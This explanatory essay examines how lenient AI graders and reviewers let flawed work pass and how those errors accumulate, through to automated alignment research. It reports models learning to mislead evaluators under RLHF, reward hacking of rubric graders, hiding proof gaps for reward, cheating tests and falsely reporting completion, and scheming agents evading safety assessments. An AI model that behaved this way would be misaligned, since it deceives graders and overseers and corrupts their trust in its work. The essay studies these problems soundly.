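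*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compares AI judges' verdicts with test results, using changes from 35 agent submissions on 250 issues in the same benchmark. It reports that a judge can be highly accurate on successful changes and still accept many failed ones. On the same issue, judges were also more likely to accept a failed change if it came from an agent that solves more issues overall. Some of these accepted failures may be valid fixes that the tests wrongly rejected. But if stronger agents' mistakes are more convincing, the same judge will accept a larger share of failed changes after a team upgrades its agent.

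### Balanced and strict graders

Some graders are not lenient on average. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built ProofGrader, which uses a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem, runs OpenAI's o3 model five times and combines the scores. On 435 AI-written proofs of competition problems, marked from 0 to 7, its average score was within 0.01 of the experts' average. It gave too much credit to 10.8% of the proofs and too little to 12.2%. These figures appear to count only errors of at least two points, because their sum roughly matches the share of proofs on which ProofGrader was that far off.

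Even when a grader's harsh and generous errors balance out, the generous ones can still be serious, because someone may go on to use a false proof. ProofGrader sometimes treated a fatal logical error as a minor gap in justification, or rewarded a proof for following the structure of the marking scheme when its main claim was false. When it was too harsh, it often deducted marks twice for one flaw or required a justification for every tiny step.

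An AI grader tended to score weaker answers lower than business school faculty did in an internal study by Peregrine, the company that sells the grader. AACSB's *Scoring Students' Critical Thinking at Scale* (2026), a sponsored article, describes the study. Ten or eleven teachers and the AI scored 50 answers in each of five subjects. Overall, the AI agreed with the teachers about as well as they agreed with each other, or better.

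AACSB also reports that faculty at 13 institutions who reviewed the AI's scores on real assessments left at least 90% of them unchanged. On the most disputed criterion, which asked students to recognize assumptions and biases, faculty raised 80.7% of the scores they changed. They seem to have given credit for ideas that students had only implied. The high acceptance rate is weaker evidence because faculty saw the AI's score before giving their own and may have deferred to it.

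Graders can also be too literal. *Veritas* (2026) tested the AI judge for MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which AI agents use software tools. The judge compares each answer with a list of facts, and its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off. On 100 tasks, it still rejected numbers that were 4% off, and on 47 it rejected correct paraphrases. On 25 tasks, it didn't give full credit even to an exact copy of the reference facts.

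The same paper also found the opposite error in a coding benchmark whose checks are hand-written programs. It removed one piece of each official solution at a time, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one incomplete version still earned full marks.

### Which way a grader errs

AI graders are much more accurate when they can compare the work with a reference solution and a marking scheme. When Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues ran o3 once without either, it scored proofs 0.92 points too high on average. With both, its scores were almost exactly right on average. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, scored proofs 2.6 points too high with neither and 1.8 points too high with both.

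Details of the wording may matter less once the grader has a good rubric. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric that penalized using advanced theorms without proof, and its agreement with the experts hardly changed. However, the experts had used only the first rubric, so there was no reason to expect the second to increase agreement.

AI graders also tend to err more on weak work. Without a reference or marking scheme, o3 gave proofs worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) found a stronger pattern when nine openly available models reviewed scientific papers on a ten-point scale. The models' scores were off by about 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that human reviewers had rated 3 or below, but by 1 point or less on papers rated 7 or above.

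These models' average scores ranged from 7.6 to 9.0, so they rated nearly everything highly. Their accuracy on the best papers therefore doesn't show that they judge strong papers well. A program that gave every paper an 8 without reading it would also look accurate on the best papers and very inaccurate on the worst.

Graders may also favor work by their own model, but the evidence is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high and o3's almost exactly right, which is consistent with favoritism. But DeepSeek-R1 also overrated Gemini's proofs, by 0.96 points, and o3 overrated them by 0.31 while underrating its own. Gemini's proofs may simply have looked better than they were.

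AI graders are therefore most likely to accept weak work when it has the form of a complete answer and the grader is a weaker model or has no marking scheme. They are most likely to reject sound work when it leaves a step unstated or words the answer differently from the reference. A test of the grader will miss the first problem if it contains mostly strong work, and the second if it contains mostly weak work.

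### From verdicts to rewards

Developers also use AI graders to train models by reinforcement learning. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same question and a grader scores them. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average. The model learns whatever raises the score, including anything that exploits the grader's errors.

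Suppose a model can't complete a proof and can either admit the gap or hide it. If the grader fails every admitted gap but passes 38% of the hidden ones, admitting the gap earns an average reward of 0 and hiding it earns 0.38. Training will then make hiding gaps more common, even if nobody intends the model to bluff.

Rewarding only final answers has a similar effect, because it also rewards faulty methods that happen to reach the right answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained this way still often write invalid proofs and often judge incorrect proofs to be valid, even when the flaws are obvious.

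In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) provided early experimental evidence that models can learn to convince human evaluators even when the models are wrong. This happened when they trained models to answer questions and write programs using an imperfect reward. For comparison, they trained other models with a reward for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. These models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the question-answering task, their explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators said they were unsure. Rewarding only correctness removed the incentive to mislead but didn't teach the models to make good work easy to check.

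### A grader with a grader of its own

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeekMath-V2 using a grader that reads the whole proof. The grader, which Shao and colleagues call a verifier, gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. Under its rubric, a proof that cites a paper for a step instead of proving it can't get full marks. That rule would have penalized ChatGPT's false citations in First Proof's June tests, but it would also penalize a proof that correctly cites a standard theorem.

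The researchers trained the verifier on proofs that experts had scored. If the expert gave a proof the score *s* and the verifier gave it *v*, the verifier's reward was

1 − |*v* − *s*|.

This rewards the verifier only for the right score, so it could correctly give a flawed proof 0 while citing an error that wasn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing faults lowered the reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same.

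The check therefore made the criticism more trustworthy but didn't make the verifier better at catching flaws, because it mainly filters out false faults, while a lenient verifier misses real ones. To catch more real flaws, Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each proof many times. When they labeled new proofs automatically, they gave each proof the lowest score from its analyses if enough of the analyses that gave that score passed the meta-verifier's check. A proof got a 1 only if no analysis had found a genuine fault.

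Repeated readings by one model aren't independent. If they were, and each had a 10% chance of catching a certain flaw, 64 readings would catch it 99.9% of the time. But a model that doesn't recognize a kind of circular argument may miss it every time, as all seven graders did with the algebra proof in QEDBench.

Shao and colleagues also rewarded the model for judging its own proofs honestly. Its reward for a properly formatted answer was

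0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the self-assessment).

The self-assessment scored well if the model's score for its own proof matched the verifier's and the faults it reported were real. A model that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it says so and the verifier agrees, but nothing if it claims the proof is perfect and the verifier finds it worthless.

The incentive depends on how easy the verifier is to fool. Let *p* be the chance that the verifier gives the worthless proof a 1. Claiming perfection then earns *p* on average. Admitting the flaw earns 0.24 when the verifier finds it and 0.76 when the verifier misses it, assuming a well-written self-assessment. Honesty therefore pays better when

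0.24(1 − *p*) + 0.76*p* > *p*,

which means *p* < 1/2. A verifier that passed unsound proofs as often as GPT-5.2 Pro did in QEDBench would still reward honesty, but one as lenient as Llama 4 Maverick would reward bluffing. The calculation also takes the proof as given. A model could instead rewrite the proof to make the flaw harder to see, and most of the reward still depends on what the verifier thinks of the proof.

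The method worked well on competition problems. Human experts judged that DeepSeekMath-V2 fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. On the problems it didn't solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

### Learning to satisfy the rubric

Medical and scientific questions often have no single correct answer to check against, so developers may reward an answer by the share of rubric criteria that an AI grader marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) first measured how reliably several models apply such criteria by comparing each model's verdicts with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows each kind of error as a share of all verdicts,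 so the figures aren't comparable with QEDBench's rates.

| Grader | Wrongly credited, medical | Wrongly denied, medical | Wrongly credited, science | Wrongly denied, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All four graders erred more often toward giving credit, and the weakest did so by far the most.

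Mahmoud and colleagues then trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. At regular intervals, they measured the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

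On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, improved at first and then lost a quarter of its gain, even though the scores GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving on HealthBench when training ended.

The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug's benefit but not its risk. In the second, the grader credited an answer for something it had only hinted at. In the third, the grader accepted a related but different claim. The mix barely changed during training and was nearly the same for both graders. The model seems to have mostly produced more of the kinds of answers that the grader already credited wrongly, rather than finding new ways to gain undeserved credit.

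Even a grader that applies a rubric perfectly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. When the three strong models used the rubrics, they chose the trained model's medical answers over the original model's on 85.8% of questions, even though GPT-OSS-120B had been the grader in training. When they judged overall quality without the rubrics, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4% of questions. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

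The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain and about 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer includes is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong, and a model can gain points by writing longer answers that mention more things. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and AI models made both sets of judgments.

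### Making rubric rewards harder to exploit

A better grader helps most with the first of these problems, but it costs more to run. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell when to stop training without using stronger graders. They show the model the rubric and have it write answers, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In their experiments, it peaked at about the same time as the stronger models' scores, while the training grader's scores could keep rising long after.

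Another approach is to require the grader to give evidence. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric while leaving out the required derivation or explanation. The researchers flagged such answers and regraded them with a grader that had to quote the text that met each criterion. This makes it harder to get credit for missing content, but the quoted text may still be false.

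In that study, all eight answers to the same question eventually got full marks in 41.2% of cases. The rubric scores then no longer showed which answer was best, so a lenient grader can also leave the model with nothing to learn from.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly removes some of the rubric's criteria at each training step. Because any criterion might be missing, it is harder for the model to learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses. Removing 30–50% of the criteria worked best. All answers to the same question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. The method can't make up for criteria the rubric never included, such as factual accuracy.

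*RubricArmor* (2026) addresses that gap by repairing defects in the rubrics before training starts. This can be combined with methods applied during training, such as dropout. Repair still depends on someone noticing what a rubric is missing, and an omission may affect the model's answers only after many rounds of training. Developers would therefore also need to read a sample of the highest-scoring answers during training, without consulting the rubric.

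## How errors that pass review accumulate

People build on work that has passed review. Programmers add features to merged code, and mathematicians cite published theorems instead of proving them again. The number of flaws they inherit depends on how much of the submitted work was flawed and how much of that flawed work the reviewer approved.

### From pass rates to inherited flaws

Let *u* be the share of submitted work that is unsound, and let the reviewer pass a share *S* of the sound work and a share *U* of the unsound work. The unsound share of the accepted work is then

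*uU* / [*uU* + (1 − *u*)*S*].

Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions are unsound. The lenient reviewer described earlier passes 96% of sound work and 40% of unsound work, and so accepts 864 sound pieces and 40 unsound ones. About 4.4% of the accepted work is then unsound. The strict reviewer passes 76% of sound work and 10% of unsound work, and so accepts 684 sound pieces and 10 unsound ones, which lowers the unsound share to about 1.4%.

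Both figures look low, but they matter when a result needs many accepted pieces to be sound. If *v* is the unsound share of accepted work, the chance that at least one of 20 pieces is flawed is

1 − (1 − *v*)²⁰.

This comes to about 60% for work the lenient reviewer accepted and 25% for work the strict reviewer accepted. The table shows the same calculation for better and worse submissions.

| Unsound share of submissions | Lenient: unsound share of accepted work | Lenient: at least one flaw in 20 | Strict: unsound share of accepted work | Strict: at least one flaw in 20 |
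|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 16% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 60% | 1.4% | 25% |
| 30% | 15.2% | 96% | 5.3% | 67% |

The share of accepted work that is flawed can be higher for a strict reviewer when 30% of submissions are unsound than for a lenient reviewer when 10% are. Judging how reliable accepted work is therefore requires knowing the quality of the submissions as well as the reviewer's strictness.

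The formula for 20 pieces assumes that flaws are independent, meaning that a flaw in one piece doesn't make a flaw in another more likely. If all 20 relied on the same quotation of a theorem, and either all were flawed or none were, the chance of at least one flaw would be only 4.4% with the lenient reviewer, but any flaw would affect all 20. The average number of flawed pieces is about 0.9 in both cases.

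### Flaws that do no harm

A flaw in one of the 20 pieces doesn't necessarily make the final result wrong. The result may use only the sound parts of that piece. The piece may also state something true for a bad reason, which leaves the result true but with a gap in its proof. Or somebody may find the flaw and repair it in time. If 80% of accepted flaws are harmless or get repaired, the chance that the 20 pieces contain a harmful, unrepaired flaw falls from 60% to about 16% for the lenient reviewer, and from 25% to about 6% for the strict one.

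Mathematicians recently had a chance to see how such errors add up in a very long proof, the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. Even if each of 500 articles had only a 1% chance of being flawed, independent of the others, the chance that all of them were sound would be about 0.7%.

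Axiom, an AI company, directed dozens of AI agents to translate the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, so that a computer could check every step. This took 24 days and about 43 million lines of code. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all of them minor and correctable. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues also describe a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key theorem in the classification. They avoided the problem by using a different argument. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, writes that the theorem's proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

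So the literature did contain flaws, as expected from the arithmetic for a proof this long, but the classification still held. One likely reason is that specialists had used its central statements for decades, and a false one would probably have led somebody to a contradiction. Less famous results get much less of this informal testing.

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. The AI flagged mistakes in five, all of which he confirmed. One was in his own 2023 paper, where a proof misdescribed part of the maps it was about. Five is a minimum, because the AI may have missed other mistakes.

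Castillo-Ramirez adds that mathematicians rarely correct such mistakes in public. The paper stays as it is, and specialists pass the correction on among themselves. This protects only people who know the right specialists. A newcomer, or an AI system with access only to the published version, may build on the mistake.

### Documents that AI models edit many times

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how errors accumulate in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They gave 19 AI models real documents, including accounting ledgers, recipes and sheet music, from 52 fields. Each model made 20 edits in a row to the same document, and nobody corrected its mistakes between edits.

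The edits came in pairs, with the second undoing the first. In one pair, a model had to split a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document, so any difference in content counts as damage. A program written for each field compares the two versions by meaning. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it considerably.

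In the table, a large loss means a drop of at least 10 points during a single pair of edits.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

The three strongest models lost about 25% of a document's content on average. Large losses, rather than an accumulation of small mistakes, account for at least 80% of each model's damage. A reviewer who spot-checks one of GPT-5.4's 20 edits will usually find little wrong, and may conclude that the other 19 are fine too.

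Large losses accumulated more slowly than they would under the independence assumption. GPT-5.4 had a large loss in the first pair of edits in 13.9% of runs. If every later pair had carried the same independent risk, 78% of runs would have had a large loss after ten pairs, but only 55% did. The average score fell to 71.5%, whereas a constant rate of loss would have reduced it to 56%. Some documents are probably much harder to edit than others, and these would tend to go wrong early. Most documents also had fewer than ten possible pairs of edits, so the later rounds repeated tasks that a model might already have handled well.

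When Laban and colleagues extended the runs to 100 edits for four of the models, all four kept losing content, though more slowly, and GPT-5.4 ended below 60%.

A short test can be a poor guide to how a model performs over long use. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but ended at 48.3% and 64.1%. Irrelevant files in the same folder made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's score at first, but after 20 edits it scored 6 points lower with them than without.

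The experiment had no reviewer, so it shows what would happen if every edit passed. A careful human reviewer would catch some of the damage, but an AI grader might not catch much. Laban and colleagues tried other ways of comparing the documents, including asking GPT-5.4 to judge them, and the results accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in the scores from their own programs. The strongest models did most of their damage by altering content, whereas weaker ones mostly deleted it. A few changed amounts are harder to notice at a glance than the loss of half a document.

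Ordinary work seldom requires undoing every edit, so a 25% loss doesn't predict what a typical office would see. The models also date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well do better. Among OpenAI's models, the final score rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months. The damage also depended heavily on the type of document. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models completed all 20 edits with essentially no loss.

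### Accumulation or only more work

The Python result is encouraging for software, but code can remain intact after an edit and still become harder to maintain. Maintainers in METR's study rejected many working changes for that reason. To find out whether flaws are accumulating in a project, someone has to follow the code after the merge and separate accumulation from growth in the amount of code.

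Suppose a team merges 100 changes a month and 4.4 of them are flawed, as with the lenient reviewer. Each month the team finds and fixes a tenth of the flaws still in the program. The number of flaws then rises until it levels off at 44, where the team fixes as many each month as it adds.

If an AI agent doubles the number of changes, the number of flaws will level off at 88. But the program may also grow twice as fast, so a given stretch of code may be no worse than before, and the rise is only an increase in volume. If the number of changes instead stays at 100, but the code becomes so tangled that the team fixes only a twentieth of the remaining flaws each month, the total also rises to 88, with no extra code to account for it. This is accumulation in the full sense, because old flaws are making new ones harder to remove.

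A study that only counts bugs before and after a team adopts AI agents can't distinguish these cases. A study that could would need to count flaws relative to the size of the program, follow the same projects for a long time, and compare them with similar projects that don't use agents. Merge records can't replace such a study because a merge reveals little about later code quality.

If 1% of accepted papers contain a false citation, a conference that accepts 10,000 papers will publish about 100 such papers, and one that accepts 20,000 will publish about 200. The total doubles, but readers are no more likely to find a false citation in any given paper.

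The errors accumulate when authors copy references from one another without opening them. Suppose each false citation leads to an average of *m* copies in later papers, and authors copy those at the same rate. As long as *m* is below 1, every original error eventually produces a total of

1 / (1 − *m*)

false citations, counting the original. With *m* at 0.5, the total is two, and with *m* at 0.9 it is ten. If *m* reaches 1, the number keeps growing until somebody intervenes. A count of false citations in accepted papers is therefore more informative if it separates new errors from copied ones. Authors may be especially inclined to copy a reference to a real paper that doesn't support the claim, because a quick search will confirm that the paper exists.

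### OpenAI's 372 mathematics problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model on 372 open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a procedure for revising the manuscripts after publication and said that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the claims four days later. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems (about 234) and solutions to special cases of another 27% (about 100). These labels describe the claimed extent of each solution and are not reviewers' verdicts, so a "full solution" could still have a gap.

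By Leech and colleagues' count, about 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. In November, Quanta Magazine put the share released with formal proofs at about a third. The two may have counted different things, such as problems and manuscripts, but on either figure most of the results had no machine-checked proof at release. Leech and colleagues also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Many of Aletheia's technically correct answers to the Erdős problems would have failed that check.

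OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. The Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised 14 others. The changes included repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation.

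The three withdrawals make up 0.4% of the manuscripts, and the withdrawals and revisions together make up 2.4%. These figures aren't error rates, because they cover only the first few days, when nobody could have read more than a small part of the release closely. Some of the revisions also didn't concern errors in a proof.

One sign error led to three withdrawals, which also shows that these manuscripts are far from independent. The model's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, is 62 pages long and depends on two other new manuscripts from the same release. If each of the three had an independent 95% chance of being right, there would be an 86% chance that all three were right.

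Reviewers make the best use of their time by checking the most heavily used results first. Four other manuscripts cite the model's 199-page paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, so a mistake there would have spread further than most. OpenAI published a Lean proof of that result, and somebody outside the company has replicated the check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so it is fairly easy to confirm that the computer checked the right claim.

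Machine checking is especially valuable because most attempts failed. Leech and colleagues report that the model tried about 4,000 problems, so it claimed results on roughly 9%. Suppose every attempt had produced something that looked like a proof, and 372 of these were sound. The lenient reviewer would have accepted 357 sound proofs and 1,451 unsound ones. Even the strict reviewer would have accepted 363 unsound proofs and only 283 sound ones. Many of the failures presumably never looked like proofs, and OpenAI may have had much better ways of filtering them. But when sound work is this rare, ordinary review struggles to separate it from unsound work, while a Lean proof of the right statement settles whether the result is correct.

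OpenAI's spokesperson described the corrections as part of an iterative process, according to 金融界. A group of mathematicians who want to protect the field from AI objected that nobody had asked for the work. Their complaint is partly about who has to do the correcting, since mathematicians need far more time to read 722 manuscripts than the model needed to produce them.

OpenAI changed its approach for its next release, on October 26. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says the company had asked outside experts to organize groups to understand the new results. The label "raw research data" sets a lower standard for release than "proof" does, and it is safer for readers as long as they wait for the experts before building on the results.

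### Errors in automated alignment research

In alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, correction might come too late. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, consider this problem in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*.

In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents helps to research whether the next generation is safe. The result is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming either, so their argument concerns honest mistakes and careless shortcuts. It goes roughly as follows:

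1. A safety assessment requires judgments that people make badly. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and see whether it takes it. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and decide how much it proves.
2. Research of this kind will therefore contain errors that reviewers miss, whether people or AI agents produce it.
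3. Training agents to win human approval leaves them with the errors that human reviewers are least likely to notice.
4. Agents that share training data and internal weights also tend to make the same errors.
5. Anyone who combines their findings as if they were independent will be too confident in the total.
6. Developers may then deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

Step 3 means that training agents on lenient verdicts can make a reviewer less reliable even if the reviewer's standards stay the same. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers are unsound, 50 with obvious errors and 50 with subtle ones. The reviewer passes 10% of the papers with obvious errors, 80% of those with subtle errors and 96% of the sound ones, so about 5% of the accepted papers are unsound. If training leaves the number of unsound papers at 100 but 90 of them now have subtle errors, the figure rises to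 7.8%.

Step 5 is about evidence that is supposed to act as a backup. Say there is a 20% chance that the next agent is scheming. A study always clears an agent that isn't scheming, and clears a scheming one 30% of the time. If ten independent studies all clear the agent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about one in 700,000.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten studies share a false assumption that would make them clear any agent, even a scheming one. The chance of scheming is then about 1.2%, more than 8,000 times higher than without that risk, and further studies with the same assumption will hardly reduce it. Shared errors do only harm here, because ten studies were run so that some would be right if others were wrong. In the earlier case, where a result needed all 20 of its pieces to be sound, shared errors had the benefit of making a flaw somewhere less likely.

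Bowkis and colleagues give three more reasons to expect trouble. AI agents may make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers don't think to look for. They may produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. And the agents' arguments may eventually become too difficult for people to follow.

The steps differ greatly in how much evidence they have:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
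| 1. People judge some research badly | Historical cases, such as physicists' long belief in a substance that carried light waves, and the unreliability of findings in psychology |
| 2. AI research contains errors | On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples |
| 3. Training favors errors that reviewers miss | The experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which models learned to convince people of wrong answers and faulty programs |
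| 4. AI errors are shared | All seven AI graders in QEDBench gave full marks to the same circular proof |
| 5. Combined assessments are overconfident | A hypothetical example of ten papers that share an assumption |
| 6. The mistake surfaces too late | An argument about the stakes |

The evidence for step 2 shows that errors exist, but Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current ones are fairly easy to catch. The evidence for steps 3 and 4 comes from other kinds of work, though there seems to be little reason for alignment research to be exempt. The arithmetic in step 5 is sound, but how much it matters depends on how often the studies share a mistake, which the arithmetic doesn't establish.

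### Whether later work would expose the mistakes

Joe Carlsmith makes a more hopeful case in the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which Bowkis and colleagues name as one inspiration for the plan they examine. He is hopeful largely about empirical research, because people can test it. Other researchers can rerun an experiment, and people who later use a safety technique may discover that it doesn't work, so reviewers don't have to catch every error the first time.

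Bowkis and colleagues accept that this is how most sciences correct themselves. The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts fits the pattern, since it was found within a day and did no serious harm. But a sign error is easy to recognize once somebody points it out. Researchers may disagree about whether an agent that passes an experiment on AI honesty would also be honest when it had more to gain from lying, and rerunning the experiment won't settle the disagreement, even if the result is the same every time.

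Developers don't have to rely on a single assessment. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, and developers first use it where it can do little damage, a mistaken assessment should show up as small failures. This is a good defense of automation for problems that start small, but a weaker one if a new ability can make many findings fail at once. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to manipulate its own training. Every earlier paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at the same time, perhaps with no small failure beforehand.

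The disagreement is therefore mostly about step 6, specifically whether warning signs come before dangerous mistakes. Past experience with weaker systems is only a partial guide. Bowkis and colleagues point out that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because the models' intentions appear in their written reasoning, which may not be true of later models.

The earlier steps are easier to test. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest giving agents records of finished research projects whose results the agents can't have seen in training, then comparing the agents' conclusions with the researchers'. The first test would measure how much unsound alignment research gets past reviewers, and the second how often agents produce it.

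## How to measure and correct for lenient grading

When a lenient reviewer passes 80% of a batch of proofs, probably fewer than 80% are sound. A short calculation estimates the sound share from the reviewer's pass rates on sound work (*S*) and unsound work (*U*).

### Estimating the two pass rates

To estimate *S* and *U*, an organizer gives the reviewer calibration items, pieces of work whose quality experts have already established. The reviewer shouldn't be able to tell them from ordinary work. If the reviewer passes 96 of 100 sound items and 40 of 100 unsound ones, *S* is 96% and *U* is 40%, the same rates as the lenient reviewer in earlier examples. Both kinds of item are necessary. METR's baseline, for instance, consisted of human-written changes that projects had already merged, so it could show how often maintainers accept good code but not how often they accept bad code.

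The estimate of *U* has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 unsound items and 14 with 50. Halving the margin requires four times as many items.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let *t* be the true share of sound work in a batch. The reviewer passes a share *S* of the sound work and a share *U* of the rest, so the observed pass rate is

*r* = *tS* + (1 − *t*)*U*.

Solving for *t* gives

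*t* = (*r* − *U*) / (*S* − *U*).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the lenient reviewer passes 80% of a batch, then

*t* = (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.96 − 0.40) ≈ 0.71.

So about 71% of the batch is sound. The correction implies that about 14% of the accepted work is unsound, but it doesn't identify which pieces.

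Even a lenient reviewer can understate quality. If all the work were sound, this reviewer would pass only 96% of it. False acceptances and false rejections balance when 91% of the work is sound, and above that share the raw pass rate is too low.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to AI graders and provides a margin of error for it. If the reviewer graded *n* pieces of real work, and the organizer used *k* sound and *j* unsound calibration items, the variance of the estimate is roughly

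[ *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *t*²*S*(1 − *S*)/*k* + (1 − *t*)²*U*(1 − *U*)/*j* ] / (*S* − *U*)².

With 1,000 pieces of real work and 100 calibration items of each kind, the 71% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Grading more real work with the same calibration items can't reduce the margin below about 7 points.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 calibration items give an interval less than 10 points wide. This example is favorable because the corrected share comes out at zero, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off. For the lenient reviewer, an interval that narrow takes about 380 calibration items, even if the amount of real work graded is unlimited.

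Too few labeled examples can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to an AI judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalog. For one catalog, there were only three labeled examples of titles that didn't exist, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Kim and colleagues had 164 labeled examples when they corrected an AI model's judgments of whether two criticisms of a paper made the same point. They also reran the calculation 10,000 times on resampled data, so their intervals reflected uncertainty in both the model's error rates and its verdicts.

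It is often simpler for experts to grade a random sample of the real work. If they graded 200 pieces from the batch, their estimate would have a margin of about 6 points, slightly better than the correction with 200 calibration items. Lee and colleagues calculated that for the correction to do better, a grader that is equally accurate on sound and unsound work has to be right at least 85% of the time. At 90%, the correction does better only if between 17% and 83% of the work is sound. They tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, and none was accurate enough.

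The main advantage of the correction is therefore that an organizer can calibrate a grader once and apply the result to many later batches. Changes in the share of sound work between batches don't cause bias, as long as *S* and *U* stay the same.

### When the calibration items differ from the real work

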